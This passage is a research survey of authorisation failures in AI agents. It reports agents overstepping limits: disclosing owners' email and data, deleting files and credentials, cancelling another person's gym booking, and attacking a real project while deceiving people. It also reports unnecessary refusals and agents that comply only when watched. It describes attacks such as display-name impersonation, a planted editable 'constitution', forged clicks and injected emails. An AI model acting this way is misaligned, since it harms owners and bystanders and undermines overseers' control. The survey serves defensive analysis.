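*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes two controls that developers often treat as one. Capability gating determines which tools an agent can call. ("Capability" here means a tool available to the agent, not an unforgeable reference as in KeyKOS.) Per-call authorisation determines whether the agent may make a specific call, with specific argument values, for a given principal in a given session. Frameworks also check that arguments have the right type, but a fraudster's account number can pass that check just as a merchant's can.

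The audit covered the public source code of three products at fixed versions. LangChain, with its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex are general frameworks for building agents. The Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. In each, Mellafe Zuvic looked for a fixed rule that checks the argument values after the model produces a tool call and before the tool runs, and that refuses the call if anything goes wrong. All three products limited which tools an agent could use, but none applied such a rule by default.

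- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the format of its input, and run it. Developers can attach code that observes the call, but that code's return value does not block it. Human approval is an optional addition.
- LlamaIndex also looks up the name and runs the tool with the model's arguments. If the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error message, and the framework does not treat the request as a security event.
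- The Stripe toolkit has a list of permitted actions and can use keys with restricted scope. Within those bounds it forwards the amount, customer and other details that the model supplies. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may have further checks.

To confirm the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain agent with a simulated merchant account and gave the framework a prepared model output containing a call to change the payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call and changed the account. A companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. Because the model's output was prepared in advance, the tests show how the frameworks handle such a call, but not how often a model would make one.

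In a separate benchmark by the same author, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in an average of 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Both groups had high outliers, and the comparison has no confidence interval. Rewording the injected text to present the action as a necessary part of the user's task raised Mistral Large's attempt rate from 2.7% to 45.9%. The supplier's email uses this approach, since its request appears only to help the printer arrive.

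Mellafe Zuvic also wrote ScopeGate, a control that sits between the model and the tools. It refuses a call unless the tool is on a list, restricted arguments have approved values, any payment is within a set limit, and the call includes a key to prevent accidental repetition if the action requires one. The operator must write these rules without using model output, because an injection that can change the call might otherwise also change the rules. ScopeGate refused the payout that LangChain had run. It also refused 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that had 40 rounds and could read the reasons for each refusal.

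These results are limited because one person designed the control, the policy and the prepared attacks. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that a simple comparison with the ceiling did not catch. ScopeGate allowed all ten calls in the main test of legitimate use, but a sample that small is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false refusal rate of up to about 26%.

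The finding about the frameworks' defaults is better supported, because anyone can check it in the public code. Whether those defaults are a flaw is more debatable, and Mellafe Zuvic does not present them as product vulnerabilities. A general framework cannot include a list of the accounts or addresses each company has approved, so somebody else has to supply it. The framework could, however, prevent a payment tool from running until the developer has supplied a policy. If that policy listed the company's offices, the check would block the order to Harbour Road no matter how convincing the email was, but it would also block a legitimate delivery to Sam's home.

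### Two weeks on a shared server

The fraudster in the supplier example had to disguise a request as information, but *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) found that a stranger could often simply ask. The study ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted use of the command line, and they could rewrite their own instructions. Each had an owner, but other people could reach it through email and Discord. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The study describes 11 cases in detail, one of which took place after the two weeks, and five other attempts that did not go as the researchers expected.

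The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, including listing and transferring files and running commands, as long as the requests did not look openly harmful. One researcher claimed to be short of time and asked the agent Ash for a table of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, mostly unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it.

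A researcher impersonated Ash's owner on Discord by copying the owner's display name. In a channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the permanent user ID was different and refused. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the impostor administrative access. OpenClaw's channel adapters had also trusted display names, but in this case the model made the mistake.

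In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special rules. Ash followed these rules and tried to get other agents to shut down. It removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

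More obvious attacks failed. One agent refused instructions that a researcher had hidden in encoded text or in an image, and it dismissed fake administrator tags as having no authority. The agents' caution seems to have depended more on how suspicious a request looked than on who was entitled to make it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks "most urgently, recently, or coercively".

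The study was designed to find possible failures and does not estimate how common they are. Its setup also made obedience to strangers more likely. Shapira (2026) writes on the project's website that the agents had "a mandate to be helpful to any researcher who asked". Running a harmless command for a colleague may therefore have been within their mandate, although handing over other people's email is much harder to justify.

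*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced what information OpenClaw and three related agent frameworks give the model about the sender of a message. None provides a stable user identifier or a list of what the user may do. OpenClaw does check whether the sender is the owner, but uses the result only to block a few owner-only tools. Its security policy assumes a personal assistant with "one trusted operator", and the developers closed a report about this behaviour without planning a change. An owner who connects such an agent to a shared server breaks that assumption, perhaps without realising it.

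### Counting the authorisation failures

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) classifies seven of the 11 cases as identity or authorisation failures, two as excessive use of resources and two as outside the scope of authorisation. Kodathala built the aiAuthZ gateway, which checks agents' tool calls, and so had a reason to find many identity or authorisation failures. The table compares this classification with whether a reliable check on the requester's identity and rights would have prevented the harm in each case.

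| Case | What happened | Kodathala's class | Would the check have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash erased its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret | outside scope | Yes, a non-owner had approved the reset |
| 2 | Agents ran commands and disclosed email for non-owners | authorisation | Yes |
| 3 | Jarvis disclosed its owner's personal data | authorisation | Yes |
| 4 | A non-owner set two agents talking to each other for at least nine days | resource use | Yes, if the rules covered computing time |
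| 5 | A non-owner filled an email server with attachments | resource use | Only partly, since anyone can send email |
| 6 | A model provider cut off answers on political topics | outside scope | No |
| 7 | A researcher used guilt to make Ash delete memories and agree to leave the server | authorisation | Yes, for the deletions |
| 8 | An impostor made Ash delete its files | authorisation | Yes |
| 9 | One agent taught another how to download papers | authorisation | There was no harm to prevent |
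| 10 | Ash followed a document that a non-owner could edit | authorisation | Yes |
| 11 | An impostor made Ash send defamatory emails | authorisation | Yes |

Kodathala's total of seven is defensible, but two of the labels look wrong. Kodathala describes case 1 as an owner taking a permitted but destructive action. In the original account, a non-owner requested the reset and confirmed it twice without the owner's knowledge. Kodathala labels case 9 "cross-agent propagation", but it mainly describes two agents solving a technical problem together. If case 1 replaces case 9, the total is still seven. Counting the resource cases, which non-owners also started, would bring it to nine.

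The proportion is weak evidence about agents in general, because the researchers chose what to try and many of them tried impersonation. The seven cases also need different fixes. Cases 8 and 11 need better authentication, because Ash was mistaken about who was speaking. In case 2, the agents could have known that the requester was not the owner, but no rule limited what a non-owner could ask for. Case 10 also fits a third category, indirect prompt injection, which is how Shapira and colleagues present it.

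### If no agent ever obeyed injected text

Security researchers disagree about whether such failures are mainly a problem of prompt injection or of authorisation. Those who emphasise injection blame the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable". It argues that developers may never be able to fix this weakness completely, although they can fix a classical confused deputy. Shapira and colleagues also regard prompt injection as structural to these systems. Siu and colleagues cite *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, for the finding that defences fail when the right answer depends on context.

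Surapani and colleagues argue that the damage injected text can do depends on what the agent is authorised to do at that moment, not on how sophisticated the text is. They add that a defence that fails even a few percent of the time is too weak for irreversible actions, because an attacker can keep trying. If each of 100 emails had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

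To test the two positions, suppose that models never followed instructions in the material they read. The supplier's email would fail if the model recognised it as an instruction. An invoice that listed Harbour Road as the delivery address might still succeed, because it contains false information but no instruction. People fall for invoices with the wrong bank details even though they can tell instructions from data.

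Direct requests from unauthorised people, which led to most of the disclosures in *Agents of Chaos*, would also remain a problem. So would a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The security company Manifold Security published the flaw in July 2026, according to *AI agent security*, a report for the technology site The Next Web (Constantin, 2026). The assistant had nine built-in tasks and waited for a click before running one, but did not check whether the click came from the user. Another browser extension could forge the click with six lines of code, and the assistant would then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

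Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", a mode in which the assistant read the material silently. The assistant received one of its own tasks and carried it out with the user's real access. The attack needed no hostile text, so a model that resisted every injection would have done the same. Checking where the click came from would close this route without changing the model. Manifold showed that the route existed, but not that anyone used it against real users.

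### If every call stayed within the user's rights

Suppose instead that a perfect guard checked every tool call against the user's rights. Jarvis could no longer give a stranger its owner's email, and Ash could no longer delete files for an impostor. But many employees have the right to send goods to any address. If this employee did, the order to Harbour Road would still go through, even though the employee never wanted it.

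Kodathala encountered this limit in a simulated banking test, where the gateway's identity check did not help because the injected text and the real request both reached the tools in the same user's name. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, mostly by using a list of known payees, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to somebody new. A guard on tool calls also does not control what the agent tells its user, so an injected email could still make the purchasing agent recommend a bad supplier.

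*SudoBench* tests the two kinds of information separately. Siu and colleagues wrote 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. In each pair the request is the same, but one fact about the user's rights or the source of a document changes, so the model should act in one version and refuse in the other. The model passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. The table gives the average pass rates of ten models available in spring 2026.

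| What changes within the pair | No extra information | With verified source labels | With a list of rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the user may take the action | 4.9% | no significant change | 51.8% |
| Whether a verified colleague or an unverified person wrote the document | 6.2% | 49.6% | about 36% |
| Whether the session's rights cover a verified colleague's request | 6.2% | no significant change | 50.2% |

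Without extra information, the two versions look identical to the model, so it can pass only through random variation in its output. The source labels helped only where the source mattered. The list of rights helped in all three rows, but in the middle row this was partly because the list happened to reveal who had written the document. Siu and colleagues apply Hardy's term "confused deputy" only to the first row, where a user asks for something beyond their rights, but the term also covers the middle row, where an outsider tries to benefit from the user's rights.

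A guard outside the model can decide the first and third rows by looking up the user's rights. Siu and colleagues note that no access list is enough for the middle row, because the guard must identify which text caused the call. Surapani and colleagues would count this as part of authorisation, and want the decision to be based on records of who delegated authority to whom and where the content came from. Under this broad definition, solving authorisation would also prevent injected text from causing unauthorised actions, but only because the definition includes tracing an action back to its source, which is the hardest part of the injection problem.

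The disagreement affects practical advice less. David C doubts that anyone can eliminate prompt injection, but he recommends fixed limits on what the system can do, enforced outside the model. He also passes on a suggestion that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. Under that rule, the purchasing agent could not use the company card while handling the supplier's email. It would need another way to finish a legitimate order, such as asking the employee to approve the address.

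Blocking unauthorised calls also doesn't make a model carry out legitimate ones. Siu and colleagues calculated that a perfect guard, which stopped every unauthorised call in their test, including those that require knowledge of the source, would raise the pass rate only to 62.9%. The models failed to complete the other 37.1% of legitimate requests. In a sample of 500 of these failures, 22% were refusals in which the model objected that the material was sensitive but cited no missing permission.

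## Do agents stay within their authority when nobody attacks them?

An agent can exceed its authority even when nobody attacks it. Suppose the only shop with Sam's label printer in stock offers fast delivery only to paying members. The purchasing agent buys a membership. The total stays under 500 dollars, and the printer reaches Sam by Friday. No hostile text influenced the model and every check passed, but the employee had asked only for a printer.

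To stay within its mandate, an agent has to work out which permissions its task needs, choose the less powerful tool when either of two would do the job, and ask when the mandate is unclear. Researchers have tested these abilities separately.

### Working out what a task needs

In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked models to write permission policies. Their benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 tasks for an agent that works through a computer's command line. The model sees the task and the files, and lists which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Automatic tests checked whether the model's policy let an agent finish the task and whether it let an attack succeed.

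Yan and colleagues found that leading models often left out a permission that some step required while also granting access that the task never used, sometimes to sensitive files. A comparable policy for the purchasing agent would give it access to the whole mailbox but not permission to save the invoice. A developer could not correct both mistakes just by making a model stricter or more generous.

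Giving the models more time to reason did not help. Each made its own kind of error more consistently, allowing either so much access that it was exposed to attack or so little that tasks could fail. Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then reviewed the list and removed any entry it could not justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and made attacks less successful against every model tested.

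A task may also have more than one least-privilege set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) analyses the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For 29.8–33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, more than one minimal set of permissions was sufficient, and the alternatives always authorised different operations. The share for Google was 3.2%. Ranking permissions by level often fails to identify a single best set, because the levels are coarse. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to one grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can request an operation) and another that reaches 11. A benchmark that accepts only one policy as correct could therefore penalise a model for choosing another that is also minimal.

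### Choosing between tools that would both work

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested which tools agents choose in a simulation called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. If the task is to answer a question about a calendar, for instance, one tool might read only the calendar while another opens the whole workspace, including email and files. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task by itself.

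The agent has up to five turns, and its calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. A tool choice is over-privileged if the agent has not yet ruled out some sufficient tool with a lower privilege level. In practice, the agent may use a powerful tool only after it has tried all three weaker ones.

Six of the eleven models broke this rule in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, did so in 64.9% and 55.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failed calls made even the more careful models much more likely to use a higher-privilege tool. GPT-5.2 started with such a tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to a higher-privilege tool in 13 scenarios after trying one lower-privilege tool, and in 35 after trying two.

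A person might also try something different after two lost connections, and outside a simulation the third tool might not work. The rule is strict, so these rates are better for comparing models than for estimating harm.

Models may not notice which tools are more powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and added each tool's privilege class and cost to its description. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while irrelevant details in the same format had no such effect. On most models, however, the information mainly led agents to try the weaker tools before switching to more powerful ones. When the researchers also told the agent to use the least privilege it could, seven of the eight models completed more scenarios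 without any higher-privilege tool. The best result was 51.1%, up from 18.8%.

ToolPrivBench needs a clear ranking of tools to score these choices. The benchmark *FORTIS* (2026) needs a similar ranking for an agent's skills (packaged instructions for a type of work). It assigns each skill a level from 0 to 4 and guarantees that each request has a single lowest sufficient level. Agents working with real services will not always have such a clear choice, as the Microsoft permissions show.

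### Asking when the mandate is unclear

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each containing an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, refuse, ask for a missing fact ("Which of these two printers did Sam mean?") or ask for permission ("May I take out a membership?"). An agent may need permission even when it knows all the facts.

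Forty-eight pairs of scenarios, each meant to differ in one feature, test whether that feature changes the model's decision. The rate at which models took the proposed action fell by 78.3 to 100 percentage points when the user had not requested it, by 16.7 to 63.3 points when it was irreversible, and by 0 to 65 points when a mistake would have worse consequences. However, 13 of the 24 pairs for irreversibility and consequences also differed in some other way. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference.

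The models were much less cautious when they had to do the work. Pochampally used the same 48 pairs to build 48 tasks with simulated tools, and no longer showed the model a proposed action. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of the tasks, even though it could always ask. The two settings differ in several ways, including the format of the answer, so the experiment does not identify the cause. The results do undermine the practice of using a model's judgements about proposed actions to predict what it will do as an agent.

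People also disagree about when an agent should ask. Three computer science students labelled the 156 scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79. When the user had not requested the action, 52.8% of the students' votes favoured going ahead. A model that always asks in such cases may be more cautious than its user wants.

Most of the difficulty disappeared when Pochampally gave three of the models explicit policies in ordinary language. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and on cases where they should ask, was 97.3% to 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The employee could probably have prevented the membership with a written rule that the agent must ask before accepting any recurring charge, but would have had to think of recurring charges beforehand.

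### Where the 17.1% figure comes from

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026) surveyed 39 papers and reported that "benign but out-of-scope agent actions" occur at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. None of the access control papers it surveyed addressed such actions. The 17.1% figure comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where it has a narrower meaning.

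Qu and colleagues gave coding agents ordinary requests in environments that contained traps. In one example, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four agents in the example also deleted the credentials. An action counts as overeager if the prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a predefined list of sensitive places. In this research, "benign" describes the user's request, and the agent's action can still do serious damage.

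One test used 76 scenarios, each with two versions of the prompt that differed only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model GLM-4.6, overstepped in none of the scenarios with the statement and in 13 (17.1%) without it. Other models had higher rates. MiniMax-M2.7 reached 21.1% in the same test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 27.7% on the main set of 500 scenarios.

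The effect of the consent statement also depends on the scenarios. Researchers selected the 76 scenarios by hand. In the larger set, where other features varied at random, removing the statement raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 points. This weakens the finding that the statement has a large effect, but not the finding that agents overstep. The table gives the rates on the larger set for three models in four agent products.

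| Agent product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The software around the model mattered more than the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, had the lowest rate with every model and completed slightly more tasks than the others. But its figures leave out runs that timed out, which may make its results look better than they are. The products were also tested without the permission prompts that some of them can show, so users who keep those prompts on may get different results.

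Runs were flagged as overeager using a fixed set of rules. A person re-examined 50 runs and found that every overeager run among them had been flagged, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, which was among the most frequently flagged in the more permissive products, so the true rates of overeager runs in those products are probably somewhat lower.

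*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that generates scenarios designed to elicit overeager behaviour, reports a rate of 19.51% across four agents and five models. Both studies chose scenarios that give agents opportunities to overstep, and ordinary work may offer fewer of them. AuthorizationBench, which Pochampally summarises, turns 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority into 286 tasks. Agents overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Ordinary pressure led to more overstepping than prompt injection did, and agents that checked with the user first overstepped less.

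### The authorisation-execution gap

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, give a name to the difference between what a principal intended to authorise and what the agent did. They trace this gap to three sources:

- The instruction leaves out exceptions, limits or conditions for stopping.
- Material that the agent reads redirects it, as the supplier's email did.
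- Several agents share the work, and each receives only some of the limits.

In their example, a traveller named Alice asks for an economy flight the next morning for under 250 dollars. One agent selects an 8:00 flight and another finds an economy ticket for 235 dollars. A booking service then adds 28 dollars in taxes and fees without checking the budget, and Alice pays 263 dollars. Here the limit was lost as the task passed between agents. A single agent could have produced the same charge by assuming that 250 dollars referred to the advertised fare, and an advert on the booking page could have led it to buy an upgrade. A clearer instruction would help with the assumption but not with the advert, and fixing either problem would not make the booking service check the final total.

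The concept's main contribution is this link between a failure's source and its repair. Wu and colleagues do not claim to have discovered a new kind of failure. They wrote a position paper and did not test whether different investigators would assign the same failure to the same source, or whether assigning failures to sources leads to better defences.

Assigning a source can be hard even in a simple case. Wu and colleagues include misreadings of an ambiguous instruction in the authorisation-execution gap, but exclude pure capability failures, in which the authorisation was intact but the agent interpreted it poorly. The user who asked for a tidy-up did not mention the credentials, so one investigator could blame an incomplete instruction and another could say that any competent assistant would have left the file alone. If the second investigator is right, the deletion might fall outside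 the gap.

The gap also differs from excess authority. Let D be the set of effects that the agent causes in a particular run. D always lies within the effective authority E, and the agent has overstepped if part of D lies outside the mandate M. A purchasing agent that buys only the printer has not overstepped, even if it could have spent 5,000 dollars. An agent can therefore pass every behavioural test and still have permissions that are far too wide. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) treats the gap as a run-time event and excess authority as a separate, lasting flaw.

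Wu and colleagues recommend checks while the agent works, because many causes of the gap appear only after the task has begun. One check compares each proposed action with the scope of the mandate, but it relies on the agent's interpretation of the employee's intention because software cannot observe the intention itself. If the agent treats the membership as part of buying the printer, the action passes. Another check looks for unresolved exceptions before work starts, and would catch the membership only if something had identified it as an open question. DelegationBench suggests that a model is less likely to raise such questions while doing the task.

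### Overstepping on the live internet

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, report a 2026 case in which an agent tried to compromise a real software project and deceived people in the attempt. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring agents' maximum cybersecurity capability. It deliberately gave them internet access and ran them without the model providers' usual cybersecurity filters. The agent's assigned target was a simulation, but it concluded that the real project, which had a similar name, might offer a way to reach that target. It persisted even after somebody had identified the harmful change.

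Unlike the tidy-up request, this assignment was to attack something, and the test removed protections that an ordinary customer's agent would have. Lu and Bengio attribute the deception and the choice of method mainly to the model, and the ability to create accounts and contact strangers to the system around it. The unclear boundary of the assignment involved both, because the instructions did not make clear which targets and methods were allowed, and the model went ahead despite the ambiguity.

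Lu and Bengio describe a more everyday case, reported by ABC News in Australia, involving an OpenClaw agent running a Claude model. Its user was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check whether a reservation belonged to the person cancelling it, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The user, now third, immediately asked the agent to undo the change, but it could not restore the reservation. He had not asked the agent to cancel anyone's reservation, and most people would know that doing so was wrong even if the system allowed it.

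### Learned restraint or narrower permissions

*Before the Tool Call* (2026), which proposes a fixed check before every action, calls the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". On this view, the gym should have checked who owned the reservation, and the test agents should not have had access to the real project. The comparison of agent products gives some support to changing a model's surroundings before retraining it. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands.

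Narrower permissions cannot prevent every such failure, though. An agent that tidies a folder needs permission to delete files there, and ordinary folder permissions do not distinguish unwanted files from the last copy of a password. An administrator could protect the credentials file, but only if they knew it was there. In ToolPrivBench, removing the three powerful tools would prevent the over-privileged choice, but might leave the agent unable to do a later task that needs one of them.

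Lu and Bengio also describe incidents in which a configuration error connected some of Anthropic's test agents to the internet, although the agents had been told they were in a simulation. In one incident, an older Claude model continued after recognising that its target was probably real. In another, a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped. The permissions were too wide in both cases, so the outcome depended on the agent's restraint. Two incidents cannot establish that newer models are generally more restrained.

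Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop it from using tools with more privileges than a task needs. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety training method, AgentAlign, to two small models. The harmfulness score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For Ministral-8B, the rate of over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. None of the tools in these scenarios is forbidden, so a model trained to recognise harmful requests has nothing to refuse.

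Yang and colleagues then trained models to follow least privilege. The models first learned from worked examples that compare tools and treat a lost connection as a reason to retry. They then went through reinforcement learning, in which they attempted tasks and received scores, with the heaviest penalty for using a powerful tool before trying a weaker one. For Qwen3-8B, over-privileged use fell from 64.9% to 27.0% of scenarios, and scores on general tests hardly changed.

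Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks with working tools. They scored each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, breadth of effect and persistence. The excess on each dimension is max(z − r, 0), where z is the agent's highest score during the task and r is the score the task requires, so the agent is not penalised for using authority that the task needs.

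The main measure, safe success, requires the agent to complete the task with adequate evidence and no excess authority. It rose from 64.36% to 98.48% over 2,896 attempts at 500 tasks that the model had not seen in training. Most of this gain, 879 of the 988 additional safe successes, came from tasks that the original model had failed to complete. The other 109 came from a drop in tasks completed with excess authority, from 132 to 23, or from 4.56% to 0.79% of all attempts.

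The headline result also comes from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of 206 tasks, that run reached 97.63% and the other two about 86%, up from 61.65% before training. A developer who trained only once should expect a result closer to 86%. The researchers wrote both the training tasks and the test tasks. They recommend using the method alongside permission checks and isolation, not instead of them.

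Surapani and colleagues point out that research on authorisation generally assumes an agent will respect a correctly placed control, an assumption that could undermine either approach. Research on AI safety also considers agents that reason about their constraints and comply only when somebody is monitoring them. Surapani and colleagues call for tests that combine the two lines of research. Until such tests exist, good behaviour in a simulation is weak grounds for widening an agent's permissions. Even if Tu and Tu's 0.79% held for the purchasing agent, the agent would exceed its authority about eight times in every 1,000 tasks, and the card's limit would determine how much each violation could cost.

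## What happens to permissions when agents delegate to other agents?

The purchasing agent asks the search agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the search agent may need some authority to do that. Delegation means passing some of one's authority to another person, program or agent. A service at the end of a chain of delegations can check only what the earlier steps recorded.

Suppose the company opens an account with an office supplier. The account includes the right to read the trade catalogue, which contains the company's negotiated prices, and the right to pay for orders. The employee has both rights and gives both to the purchasing agent. The search agent needs only the right to read the catalogue.

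### Four ways to pass on authority

The simplest method is to share a secret. The employee pastes the account's password, or a key that programs use like a password, into the purchasing agent's settings, and the purchasing agent gives a copy to the search agent. The supplier can't tell the three apart, and the search agent can pay. In its November 2026 roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens, which let a program get new access tokens without asking the user again.

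The company can instead register the search agent with the supplier and obtain a token in the agent's own name. The supplier then knows which agent is calling but not who it is working for, which can make the agent a confused deputy. If the search agent also serves the finance department, its token may cover supplier contracts, so the agent could read a contract for an employee who has no right to see it.

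In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) observes that services often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it. South recommends delegation tokens for agents that act for users. These tokens name both the user whose authority is being used and the agent using it.

Some tokens also let each holder narrow the permissions they carry but not widen them. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design by Prakash in which the token is a chain of entries that holders can only add to. The purchasing agent could add "catalogue only" before passing the token on, and the search agent could then add "printers only" but could not restore the right to pay. According to Tallam, Prakash's implementation verifies a token in 0.049 milliseconds and rejected all 600 attempted attacks. However, narrowing is voluntary,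 so if the purchasing agent forwards the token unchanged, the search agent also receives the right to pay.

### Token exchange, field by field

OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing access tokens, which let a program use a person's account at another service without the password. For longer chains, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can trade a token for a new one that suits the next service. The table shows how the purchasing agent could request a token for the search agent.

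| Field in the request | Required? | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | yes | a fixed text that marks the request as a token exchange |
| `subject_token` | yes | the purchasing agent's present token, which identifies the employee |
| `subject_token_type` | yes | access token |
| `actor_token` | no | a token that identifies the search agent |
| `actor_token_type` | only with an actor token | signed identity token |
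| `resource` | no | the web address of the supplier's catalogue |
| `audience` | no | the catalogue's name, as the authorisation server knows it |
| `scope` | no | `catalogue:read` |
| `requested_token_type` | no | access token |

The reply contains the new token (`access_token`), what kind of token it is (`issued_token_type`) and how to use it (`token_type`). A token of type "Bearer" works for anyone who holds it. The reply should also include the token's lifetime in seconds (`expires_in`), and it must include the `scope` if the server granted something other than what the client requested. It can include a `refresh_token`, but usually doesn't.

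Most of the fields that limit the new token are optional. Without an actor token, the supplier treats the search agent as the employee, within whatever rights the token carries. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. Without a scope, the authorisation server has to decide how much to grant. Each requested scope also applies to every requested target. If the purchasing agent requests reading and paying at both the catalogue and the payment service, it is asking for four rights, although the work needs only two.

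The authorisation server validates the tokens and applies its own policy. To inform that decision, the employee's token can include a `may_act` field listing who may act for the employee. Jones and colleagues suggest using scope to limit abuse, but they do not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. They also warn that if the server does not authenticate the program making the request, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others. The exchange does not link the old and new tokens, so withdrawing the old one may leave the new one working.

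The new token might contain these fields:

- `iss`: the authorisation server that issued it
- `aud`: the supplier's catalogue, where the token is valid
- `exp`: the time at which it expires
- `scope`: `catalogue:read`
- `sub`: the employee
- `act`: the search agent, with the purchasing agent nested inside as the previous actor

The supplier can therefore trace the request back to the employee. Under the standard, however, it must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". If the company has banned the purchasing agent as unsafe, the supplier can see the agent's name in the token but may not refuse the request for that reason. To block the request, the authorisation server would have to refuse the exchange.

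### What the MCP rules add

The Model Context Protocol builds its authorisation rules on OAuth. A client must name the server it wants to use in the `resource` field, both when it asks for approval and when it requests the token, so that the token is bound to that server. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers from passing a client's token on to another service. A server that needs to call another service must use a separate token from that service's authorisation server.

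These rules matter for delegation because an agent can itself be an MCP server. If the purchasing agent reaches the search agent this way, the search agent must check that the token it receives was meant for it, and must present a different token to the supplier. A stolen copy of the first token is useless at the supplier, provided the supplier checks the intended recipient. However, a thief could use the second token there until it expired, unless it was tied to a secret key.

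However, the rules do not require the second token to identify the employee. If the search agent uses its own account with the supplier, the request can be traced only as far as that account. South noted in October 2025 that the Model Context Protocol had not yet standardised how a server authenticates itself to further services, and that developers often wrote their own solutions. Token exchange could identify both the employee and the agent in the second token, and the protocol lists it as future work.

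The server largely determines how narrow a client's first token is. The Model Context Protocol recommends that servers state which scopes a request needs. If a server does not, the client should ask for every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only what basic use requires, but if a supplier included both reading and paying, a price-comparison agent would request both.

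The table shows what the supplier can learn about the employee from each kind of credential.

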